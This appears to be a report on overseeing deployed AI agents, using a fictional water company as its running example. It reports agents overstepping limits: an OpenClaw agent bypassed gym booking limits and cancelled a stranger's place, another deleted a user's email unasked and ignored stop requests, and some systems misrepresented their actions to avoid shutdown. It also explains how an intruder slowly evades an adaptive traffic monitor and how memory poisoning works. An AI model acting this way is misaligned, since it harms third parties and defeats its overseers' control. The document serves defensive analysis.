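Retraining can go wrong without an attacker. If clerks check only the invoices that the fraud model holds, every fraudulent invoice it lets through enters the next training set labelled as genuine. The retrained model then learns to accept similar invoices. Engineers call this a feedback loop. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), illustrates a less obvious problem with the example of an imaginary retailer that regularly retrains its hiring system on the last twelve months of job applications.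 The new data are of the same kind as the old, but the system's performance may still shift slightly between demographic groups.

A note in an agent's memory works like a standing instruction, but as in the SpAIware attack, checking the software version won't reveal it.

An agent that can install a skill or edit its own instructions bypasses the company's approval of new components. Employees can do something similar. In another of CERRE's cases, the retailer's HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. These changes may alter the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

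A supplier's update is hard to notice because the product's name and screens may stay the same. The water company can ask for a dated model version that doesn't change, and run the same 100 old emails through the service every morning. If an update changes the decision on 3 per cent of emails, the chance that all 100 decisions stay the same is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The company should compare the decisions, such as the order number and date, because the wording varies even without an update.

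A system can also go wrong when it hasn't changed but another system it relies on has. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ward program now receives ratings unlike those its maker validated it on, so it may get worse at spotting patients in trouble.

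### How a detector can learn to accept an attack

Some detectors adjust themselves after each new measurement. Suppose one measures how many megabytes the email agent's machine sends each hour. It keeps a running average, which starts at 50, and raises an alarm if a value is more than 10 above that average. Each new value has a weight of 0.01 in the average.

New average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × new value

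An intruder on the machine adds just enough stolen data to each hour's traffic to reach the limit, so each new value is the old average plus 10.

New average = old average + 0.01 × 10 = old average + 0.1

| Hours since the attack began | Running average | Highest value without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 70 |
| 200 | 70 | 80 |
| 300 | 80 | 90 |

After 300 values, or twelve and a half days, the average has risen by 30 without an alarm. If normal traffic stayed at 50 megabytes an hour, the intruder has taken about 7.5 gigabytes by then. A limit fixed at 60 would have kept the theft to 3 gigabytes.

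This intruder can raise every value. An attacker who supplies only some of them, such as one dishonest supplier among many, cannot raise the average as far. If the honest values stay at the starting level, each hostile value raises the average by 0.1 and each honest one lowers it by a hundredth of the rise so far. When the attacker supplies a share *f* of the values, the two effects balance at a level that depends on *f*.

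Highest rise = 10 × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*)

With half the values, the attacker can raise the average by 10. To raise it by 30, the attacker needs three quarters of them.

The same kind of detector can miss slow wear. If a pump's vibration rises by 0.05 with every reading, the running average lags about 5 behind (0.05 ÷ 0.01). The gap never reaches 10, so the bearing can fail without a warning.

The company can keep the approved average as a second reference and have someone investigate when the running average moves more than 5 away from it. The intruder would reach that limit after about 50 hours. A weight of 0.001 would lengthen the whole attack to 3,000 hours, but the detector would also take ten times as long to adjust to real growth in traffic.

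A long run of values on the same side of the average is another warning sign. If normal values fall above and below it equally often and independently, the chance that the next 20 are all above average is about one in a million. A busy season can also produce such a run, so the company should look for a cause before it disconnects anything.

### Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot after release is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, saying it would learn from conversation, and withdrew it about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised two days after the launch. He wrote that a coordinated group of users had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had missed it despite testing Tay under many conditions.

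Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted some of its worst messages because users told it to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published a full technical account, so outsiders don't know how much Tay learned and how much it copied. Either way, strangers could change what Tay said in public, and no employee approved its messages before they appeared.

### Experiments on poisoned memory

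Outsiders can also influence an agent through its memory, even if nobody retrains the model. Early demonstrations were not very realistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discusses one called Zombie Agents, in which malicious web pages planted instructions in an agent's memory. The attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so a memory that discards duplicates would have stopped it.

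*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single exposure to an attacker's text can lead an agent to carry out the attacker's aim in any later session. Agents were given series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. Each task was a new session, and the agent carried over only what its memory system had kept. The attacker's text appeared only at the end of one tool result in the first session.

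The study compared five open-source memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. It also used a second model to improve the attacker's text over several rounds of trials. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack affected at least one later task.

| Memory system | Original text | Improved text | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
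| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

The runs in the last column began with about 50 harmless conversations, but they also mixed tasks from all four areas, so the conversations explain only part of the difference. They do seem to help, because when the agent searches its memory, it can retrieve harmless notes instead of the planted one. An agent may therefore be most vulnerable in its first weeks, when its memory is nearly empty.

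Four of the five systems stored the original text in some form in about 98 or 99 per cent of runs. Retrieval varied more, with A-MEM returning it in 90 per cent of later tasks and Graphiti in 33 per cent. Even after retrieval, the agent acted on the text about a quarter of the time or less.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants stored false memories about their users in up to 99.8 per cent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent with Kimi-K2.6. These figures measure only the first step of an attack, not the chance of harm. But a false memory can stay dormant for several conversations before it resurfaces, so a test straight after the exposure would miss it.

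Planted text can also multiply. An agent that follows it may write a new note about what it did, and a later search may find both notes. With the improved text in A-MEM, 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poisoned notes included such later copies. Deleting the original note leaves these copies in place, so the water company's agent should record which message each note came from and which older notes the agent had read when writing it. Staff can then find the copies.

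Choosing an agent that writes and retrieves memories less aggressively may reduce the risk of memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that more aggressive designs were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning.

Yang and colleagues used invented tasks in a closed environment, so their results may not apply directly to deployed products. They left evaluating defences to future work, and a product with fewer tools or stricter checks on each action could do much better. But the threat also exists outside laboratories. They cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers about people manipulating AI memory for profit.

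### A model that writes its own training data

A language model can also help change its own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. Software trains the model on these statements, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text. The researchers reinforced the statements that led to the best answers, so the model learned to write better training material. They call this material, together with any training settings the model chooses, a self-edit.

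| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after reinforcement | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. After reinforcement, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. The test had only five attempts at each of eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable, so the gain is less impressive than it sounds. Settings that people had chosen by hand solved all eight.

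People designed SEAL's procedure but did not approve the individual updates. As the model received one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. The researchers had rewarded it for learning each new passage but not for remembering the old ones, so an update could succeed by SEAL's measure while damaging earlier learning.

SEAL is much further from deployment than agent memory. Its experiments used models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and every passage came with questions and known answers, which office documents don't have. Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model, but both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings for a fixed training procedure.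 Qi and colleagues list self-evolving agents among the field's open challenges.

### Freezing, gates, staged release and rollback

The simplest control is to freeze the application, with no retraining, a read-only memory, a fixed configuration and a dated model version. The running version then stays the same as the tested one, but the conditions it works in still change. Suppose the fraud model catches 85 per cent of fraudulent invoices when it is new and loses 2 percentage points a month as thieves change their methods. Fraudulent invoices total 100,000 euros a year, as before, and testing a new version takes two working days, which costs 640 euros.

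| Retraining | Average share caught | Yearly fraud loss | Yearly cost of tests | Total in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for a year | 74% | 26,000 | 0 | 26,000 |
| Every six months | 80% | 20,000 | 1,280 | 21,280 |
| Every three months | 83% | 17,000 | 2,560 | 19,560 |
| Every month | 85% | 15,000 | 7,680 | 22,680 |

On these assumptions, freezing the model for a year costs 6,440 euros more than retraining it every three months. The frozen model also drops below the company's pass mark of 75 per cent in the seventh month. Monthly retraining costs more than it saves, and it gives an attacker more chances to insert poisoned records. Freezing makes more sense where conditions hardly change, or where the company has nobody who can test a new version.

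A gated update keeps the new version out of use until it passes its tests and a person approves it. The tests should compare it with the version people first approved. If each version only has to score within 1 percentage point of the one before, twelve monthly updates can lower the score by 12 points without failing a test, much as the intruder moved the running average. SEAL's forgetting is a reason to keep old cases in the tests as well as new ones.

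Requiring human approval works less well for an agent's memory, because nobody can carefully review hundreds of short notes. The company can instead decide which kinds of note the agent may keep. For example, ordinary software could accept a supplier's usual delivery day, chosen from a fixed list, and reject everything else, including free text and anything about payments.

In a staged release, the new version first handles a small part of the work. This is useful for large services, but a small organisation learns little from it about rare failures. The water company receives about 10,000 invoices a year, 20 of them fraudulent. If the new version handled 5 per cent of invoices for two weeks, it would process about 19, probably none of them fraudulent. Running it on every invoice alongside the old version, without acting on its answers, would raise this to about 385 invoices and perhaps one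 fraud. Either trial would reveal crashes or many false alarms, but the company needs its stored test cases to measure how well the new version detects fraud.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The company has to save the model, instructions, configuration and memory together, because an old model with a poisoned memory is still compromised. If someone discovers a false note after 30 days and the company restores the memory from before it was written, the agent also loses a month of good notes. Rollback doesn't recover payments the company has already made. If the vendor has retired the old model, rollback may be impossible, so the contract should specify how long each version stays available.

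### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices often want to improve their AI after approval, but asking the regulator to review every update would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains.

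The plan has three parts. A company outside medicine could use the same parts for its own approvals, as in this hypothetical plan for the fraud model.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change | Retraining every three months on checked invoices, with the same three features |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and introduce each change | A second person approves the labels, and the model must catch 75 per cent of fraud under attack |
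| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how to reduce the risks | More false alarms for new suppliers, so clerks review those separately for a month |

A person still makes the decision, but only once for a range of changes, and before the pressure of a particular update. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a plan may cover both automatic and manual updates, whether they apply to every device or only to a single hospital or patient. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. Changes outside the plan need a new submission, as do most changes to the plan itself. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans in all three of its main approval routes for devices.

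The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, medicine and critical infrastructure. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page says that a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after deployment, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. CERRE adds that the system must stay within the limits of that assessment as it learns.

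Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after deployment to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). The fraud model creates this kind of loop when its own misses become training data. High-risk systems must also withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

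The American and European approaches differ in who checks the planned changes. The FDA reviews the plan. Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products and biometrics do the assessment themselves, so they can describe their planned changes very broadly without an outsider's prior agreement. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider.

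The Act does not make clear whether the retailer's routine retraining or its vendor's change of model counts as a substantial modification. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question. CERRE recommends criteria and lists of examples. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules, supported or contributed to the paper's series. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to the water company if it reconfigured a model that adjusts chlorine dosing.

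An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gives organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk duties. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed them by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring and by 12 months, to August 2028, for regulated products. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) replaces the third paragraph of Article 43 but not the fourth, which contains the exemption for planned learning.

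Approving each system separately leaves a gap, as the hospital case shows. The risk program's update followed a plan its maker had declared in advance, so CERRE thinks it would probably not count as a substantial modification. The ward program didn't change. Neither maker would have to test the two together, so the hospital needs its own list of which programs use each other's output, and should retest the ward program whenever the risk ratings change.

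## Making human approval effective

Human approval means that an action takes effect only after a person agrees to it. It protects the water company only if that person can recognise a bad request and is free to refuse it. The company approves a retrained fraud model a few times a year, but its email agent could require a decision every minute.

### Before, during and after an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human control throughout an agent's work: mandatory approval before certain decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Each type of control requires something different from the person in charge.

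| What the person needs | Approval before | Live supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The action waits for a decision | Enough warning to step in before the harm happens | Review takes place while staff can still undo the action |
| Information | The exact change, where it came from and whether staff can undo it | A current view of the agent's work and of what is normal | A full log that the agent can't edit |
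| Competence | Knows what a correct order or invoice looks like | Can spot trouble quickly | Can trace an error and repair it |
| Authority | Can refuse without asking a manager | Can stop the agent without asking a manager | Can reverse actions and reduce the agent's access |

Live supervision suits slow processes, such as a model that adjusts chlorine dosing every few minutes. It works badly for an office agent that makes several changes a second, and the agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. Reviewing actions afterwards takes less time because a clerk can check many together, but it comes too late to stop a payment to a thief.

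An approver's authority to refuse is easy to overlook. A clerk who refuses to postpone a chemical delivery may have to explain the refusal to an impatient plant manager, while approving takes one click. The company should make refusing as easy as approving, and it can count how often managers overturn refusals. If nobody answers a request in time, the agent should not go ahead.

### Automation bias

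People often defer to a machine's advice even when they could tell that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those participants missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed wrong advice that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

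Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions, but does not eliminate it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of these ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82 to 45 per cent. The radiologists were reading images for a study rather than treating patients, so the size of the effect may differ in a clinic.

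A clerk at the water company could make either kind of error, by approving a wrong delivery date because the agent proposed it or by overlooking a suspicious email because the agent did not flag it. CISA and its partners warn of the second kind in industrial plants, where operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

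Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97 per cent.

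A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. Other behaviour suggests users want fewer interruptions. By June 2026, almost half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

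Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no real effect. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured.

| Result | Commands out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester refused the command | 143 (13.6%) |
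| An automated checker blocked the same command | 937 (89.0%) |
| Only the checker blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester refused it | 6 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because the automated checker lets its agent work for longer without interruption. But the finding would still be a concern even if real users were several times more careful. The water company had counted on a human check that catches 90 per cent of successful attacks, which would leave an expected loss of 4,000 euros a year.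 If the check caught only 13.6 per cent, the expected loss would be 34,560 euros a year.

The checker does less well against real mistakes than against planted ones. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

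### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer also has to stay good at the job the AI now does. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such skill loss. It cautions that the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

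Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
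| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss of skill after the AI was removed. The trial is too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a further study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal.

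The evidence does not show that using AI generally makes people worse at their work, but the possibility is serious enough to guard against. The water company could have each clerk process a few supplier emails a week without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep the clerks in practice and reveal any decline in their accuracy.

### Fitting the review into a working day

The company's agent receives about 200 emails on a working day. If each email leads to five actions, such as looking up an order or filing a message, the agent takes 1,000 actions a day.

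Reviewing everything = 1,000 × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours

Reviewing 5 per cent = 50 × 2 minutes = 100 minutes, or about 1.7 hours

At two minutes per review and 40 euros an hour, reviewing every action would require more than four full-time clerks and cost about 1,330 euros a day. Reviewing 5 per cent, or 50 actions, would cost 67 euros. Reviewing the riskiest actions may take longer, because a clerk might have to telephone a supplier. At five minutes each, 50 reviews would take just over four hours.

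A smaller number of reviews can also catch more harm, provided the company chooses the right actions.

Share of harm caught = share of harmful actions that a reviewer sees × share of those the reviewer recognises

The first row below uses the result from Anthropic's testers. The percentages in the other rows are assumed, with reviewers who get only 50 requests a day recognising half of the harmful ones.

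| What people review | Harmful actions they see | Harmful actions they recognise | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 5%, chosen well | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 5%, chosen badly | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

### Choosing the riskiest 5 per cent

The company can start from the impact and reversibility ratings it gave each action before deployment. An action needs approval if a mistake would do serious harm, or if staff could not undo the action and the agent has some freedom in what it does. The daily numbers below are invented.

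| Action | Number a day | Impact if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an email | 530 | Low | Yes | No |
| Look up an order | 270 | Low | Nothing to undo | No |
| Send a fixed acknowledgement | 110 | Low | No | No |
| Move an office delivery by up to two days | 40 | Low | Yes | No |
| Send a reply in the agent's own words | 32 | Medium | No | Yes |
| Move a delivery of treatment chemicals | 15 | High | Only if someone notices in time | Yes |
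| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 | High | Rarely | Yes |

The last three rows add up to 50 actions, or 5 per cent. If 80 actions met the rule one day, the extra 30 should wait for a clerk. Raising the threshold to clear the queue would let an attacker get a harmful request through by sending a lot of mail.

The company, not the agent, has to choose which actions need human approval, because hidden text that gets an agent to change a supplier's bank details can also get it to treat the change as routine. An agent can also misjudge a request without any attacker. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

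Ordinary software can apply the company's rule by checking which tool the agent is calling and which record it would change. A second model, which should be separate from the agent, can help with actions that are hard to list in advance. Anthropic's checker, one such model, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. In tests, the checker was less accurate when it also received the agent's messages and tool results.

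The screen where a person approves an agent's action should take its facts from the company's own records. For a change of bank details, it could show the old and new account numbers, the email that requested the change and the telephone number already on file. If the clerk sees only the agent's summary, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the clerk reads.

The 950 actions without approval still need some review. A clerk could check 20 of them, chosen at random, at the end of each day. If the clerk found no harmful action among the 400 checked in a month, the company could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful actions was below 0.75 per cent. A rate just under that limit would still mean about seven harmful actions a day, so random checks are better at showing that a rule is badly wrong than at showing that it is safe.

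### The gym booking

In August 2026, Australian media reported a case in which one well-placed approval might have prevented the harm. A Melbourne man had asked his AI agent, built with OpenClaw, to book gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent tested whether it could cancel another customer's place, and the cancellation went through. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent told him it could not restore the other customer's place.

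The man appears to be the main source for the story. Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which led many readers to doubt the story. Citing the BBC, the Romanian outlet a1.ro reports in *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport* that the incident happened in April and that he later deleted his blog post about it without explaining why. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) based its advice on the news report, so the advice does not independently confirm the story.

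If the account is accurate, asking the man to approve every step would have been a poor safeguard. He would have seen a long series of technical requests, and the one to cancel a stranger's booking might have looked like the rest. A better rule would require approval for any action that changes another person's record or that the agent cannot undo. Software could enforce this by comparing the customer number on the booking with the user's own. The approval request could then include a plain warning that the agent was about to permanently cancel someone else's place.

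Review afterwards revealed the harm, but too late to reverse it. The user's approval also offers limited protection, because the user benefits from the cancellation and the other customer has no say. The gym's software should have refused the request whoever approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises users to review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that involve other people or outside services, and software developers to scan for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

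### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

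For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not set a minimum time for each decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could write a procedure that looks compliant without knowing whether it works.

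The amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties.

| High-risk systems | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and safety components in the water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The water company's email agent probably falls outside both groups, but a model that adjusts chlorine dosing could well count as a safety component. The company has good reason to check its reviewers before the deadline, since a missed error does the same harm whether or not the law applies.

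### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued against relying on them because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse. A government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official can be blamed for the faults of the algorithm or of those who chose it.

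Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that justification before it adopts the system. Anthropic's results fit his argument well, since a company that relied on the testers' approvals would have had a person's consent on record for 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

People catch errors when they are asked for approval at the right point. Some of the 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped are known because an Anthropic employee refused the action. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for individual actions. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully.

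The two positions are compatible if approval depends on something the reviewer can check independently. A clerk who receives new bank details, for example, can ring the supplier on a known number and get information that neither the agent nor an automated checker has. An official who receives a risk score for a defendant usually has no way to tell whether it is right. Where no independent check exists, Green's objection is strong, and the company should fix the system or keep the agent away from the task instead of adding an approval button.

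### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can find out whether its approvals work by planting errors among the real requests, much as Anthropic did.

1. A manager writes realistic requests that a clerk should refuse, such as a bank change from a look-alike email address or a chlorine delivery moved past the date when stocks run out. Some should be obvious and others subtle.
2. A programmer makes sure that a planted request can't take effect even if a clerk approves it, and tests this before the trial.
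3. The manager tells the clerks that tests will take place, but not when or what they will contain.
4. The software adds about one planted request a day, at varying times, so that the company can compare the start of a session with the end.
5. The manager records whether the clerk refused it, how long the decision took and what the clerk checked.
6. The clerk learns the result the same day, and staff remove the invented request from the company's records.

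The manager should also count how many genuine requests the clerks wrongly refuse, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every planted error but also stop the work.

At one test a day, it takes months to measure precisely how many errors the clerks catch. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors in the first month, or 80 per cent, their true rate could plausibly lie between 58 and 92 per cent. After five months, a score of 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 71 and 87 per cent. The score probably overstates their normal performance, because they know about the tests and see harmful requests more often than usual.

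As with the fraud model, the company should set pass marks in advance, in this case one for each action. If the clerks do badly, it should first look at how the work is arranged. It could divide the 50 daily requests between two clerks, shorten their sessions or put the important facts at the top of the screen. Punishing a clerk for a missed test is likely to make the others refuse too many requests or hide their mistakes. If the score for bank changes stays too low after these adjustments, the company should take that action away from the agent.

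## Detecting, stopping and reporting failures

Clerks who miss one in five planted errors will let some of the email agent's harmful actions through, and most of its actions never reach a clerk. The damage to the water company depends on how soon somebody notices them, whether anyone can stop the agent, and whether the records show what it did.

### What to record

Suppose a chlorine delivery due on Tuesday doesn't arrive because the agent moved it to Thursday. To find out why, staff need a record of seven things. The entries below are invented.

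| What to record | Example entry | What it lets staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The supplier's email, with its full address and time of arrival | Whether somebody outside the company asked for the change |
| Retrieved content | Order 4417 and two notes from the agent's memory | Whether an old note influenced the decision |
| Model version | The vendor's dated version, and the company's instructions as they stood that day | Whether an update came just before the error |
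| Identity | The agent's own account, working for a named clerk | Who or what acted, and for whom |
| Tool call | "Change date" with the order number and new date | What the agent actually requested |
| Approval | The clerk's name, the time and the facts on the screen | Whether the clerk could have spotted the error |
| Result | The database accepted the change at 10.14 | Whether the action took effect |

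Log entries need a shared job number so that staff can link them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that jointly approve a payment, each keeping only a partial log. When the payment turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell which agent caused the error.

The log should contain the text the model received and the exact call it made, because running the agent again on the same email may not reproduce what it did.

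The agencies also warn that such logs grow large and repetitive. This matters less for a small organisation. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and each added 50 kilobytes, the log would reach 12.5 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a bigger problem. The log will contain suppliers' emails and bank details, so few people should be able to open it.

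If the agent shares an account with the clerks, the identity entry doesn't show which of them made a change. For example, the agent might make 60 of the account's 300 order changes in a week. At five minutes per order, staff would need 25 hours to check all 300 with suppliers, and an innocent clerk might come under suspicion in the meantime. If the agent had its own account, staff could list its 60 changes and check them in five hours.

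The entries belong on the separate log machine, where neither an intruder using the agent's account nor a faulty agent can change them. The agencies also recommend requiring a person to approve every request to delete logs, and comparing an agent's own reports with independent system logs. For example, if the agent reports that it filed 12 emails, but the mail server recorded 12 filed and one forwarded, somebody should check the forwarded email.

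### Noticing that something is wrong

A log helps only if someone reads it or software raises an alarm. The agencies advise giving priority to cases where a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. At the water company, even a single attempt to reach an unlisted address is worth investigating, because the agent's work doesn't require one. A gap in the log during working hours is also worth investigating, because someone may have switched off logging.

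Reading data without permission is harder to notice than changing it, because nothing stops working. The company can add a fake supplier to its database and raise an alarm whenever an account opens that record. This costs almost nothing and works even on an old system, as long as it logs who reads what.

### Why typing "stop" is not a stop control

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It had done well on a small test inbox, but on her real one it deleted emails without asking. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to stop it.

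Yue thought the size of the real inbox had caused the failure. When an agent's text grows too long for its model, the software replaces older parts with a summary, and she believed the summary had left out her instruction to wait. Her explanation is consistent with how such agents work.

A typed request to stop is just more text in the prompt. The agent may not read it until it has finished a series of tool calls, and the model may then give it less weight than the task. A summary of the conversation can also omit the request, as may have happened to Yue's first instruction. An attacker whose text is directing the agent can tell it to ignore such requests. The agencies add that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down.

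A stop control has to work without the model's cooperation. Each of the usual ones leaves something running.

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The broker or central checking service refuses all the agent's requests | Every new action that passes through it | Actions by any other route |
| An administrator disables the agent's account | New logins | Sessions that are already open |
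| Someone ends the program on its machine | The agent itself | Scheduled jobs, and helper agents on other machines |
| The firewall cuts off the machine | All its network traffic | Requests that other systems have already accepted |

The first is the best emergency switch for the water company, as long as the agent has no other route to its tools. Any clerk should be able to use it, including from home, because a control that works only at the agent's keyboard leaves everyone else in Yue's position. Using it unnecessarily wastes a few minutes of work, so the company shouldn't require a manager's permission.

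### A timed drill

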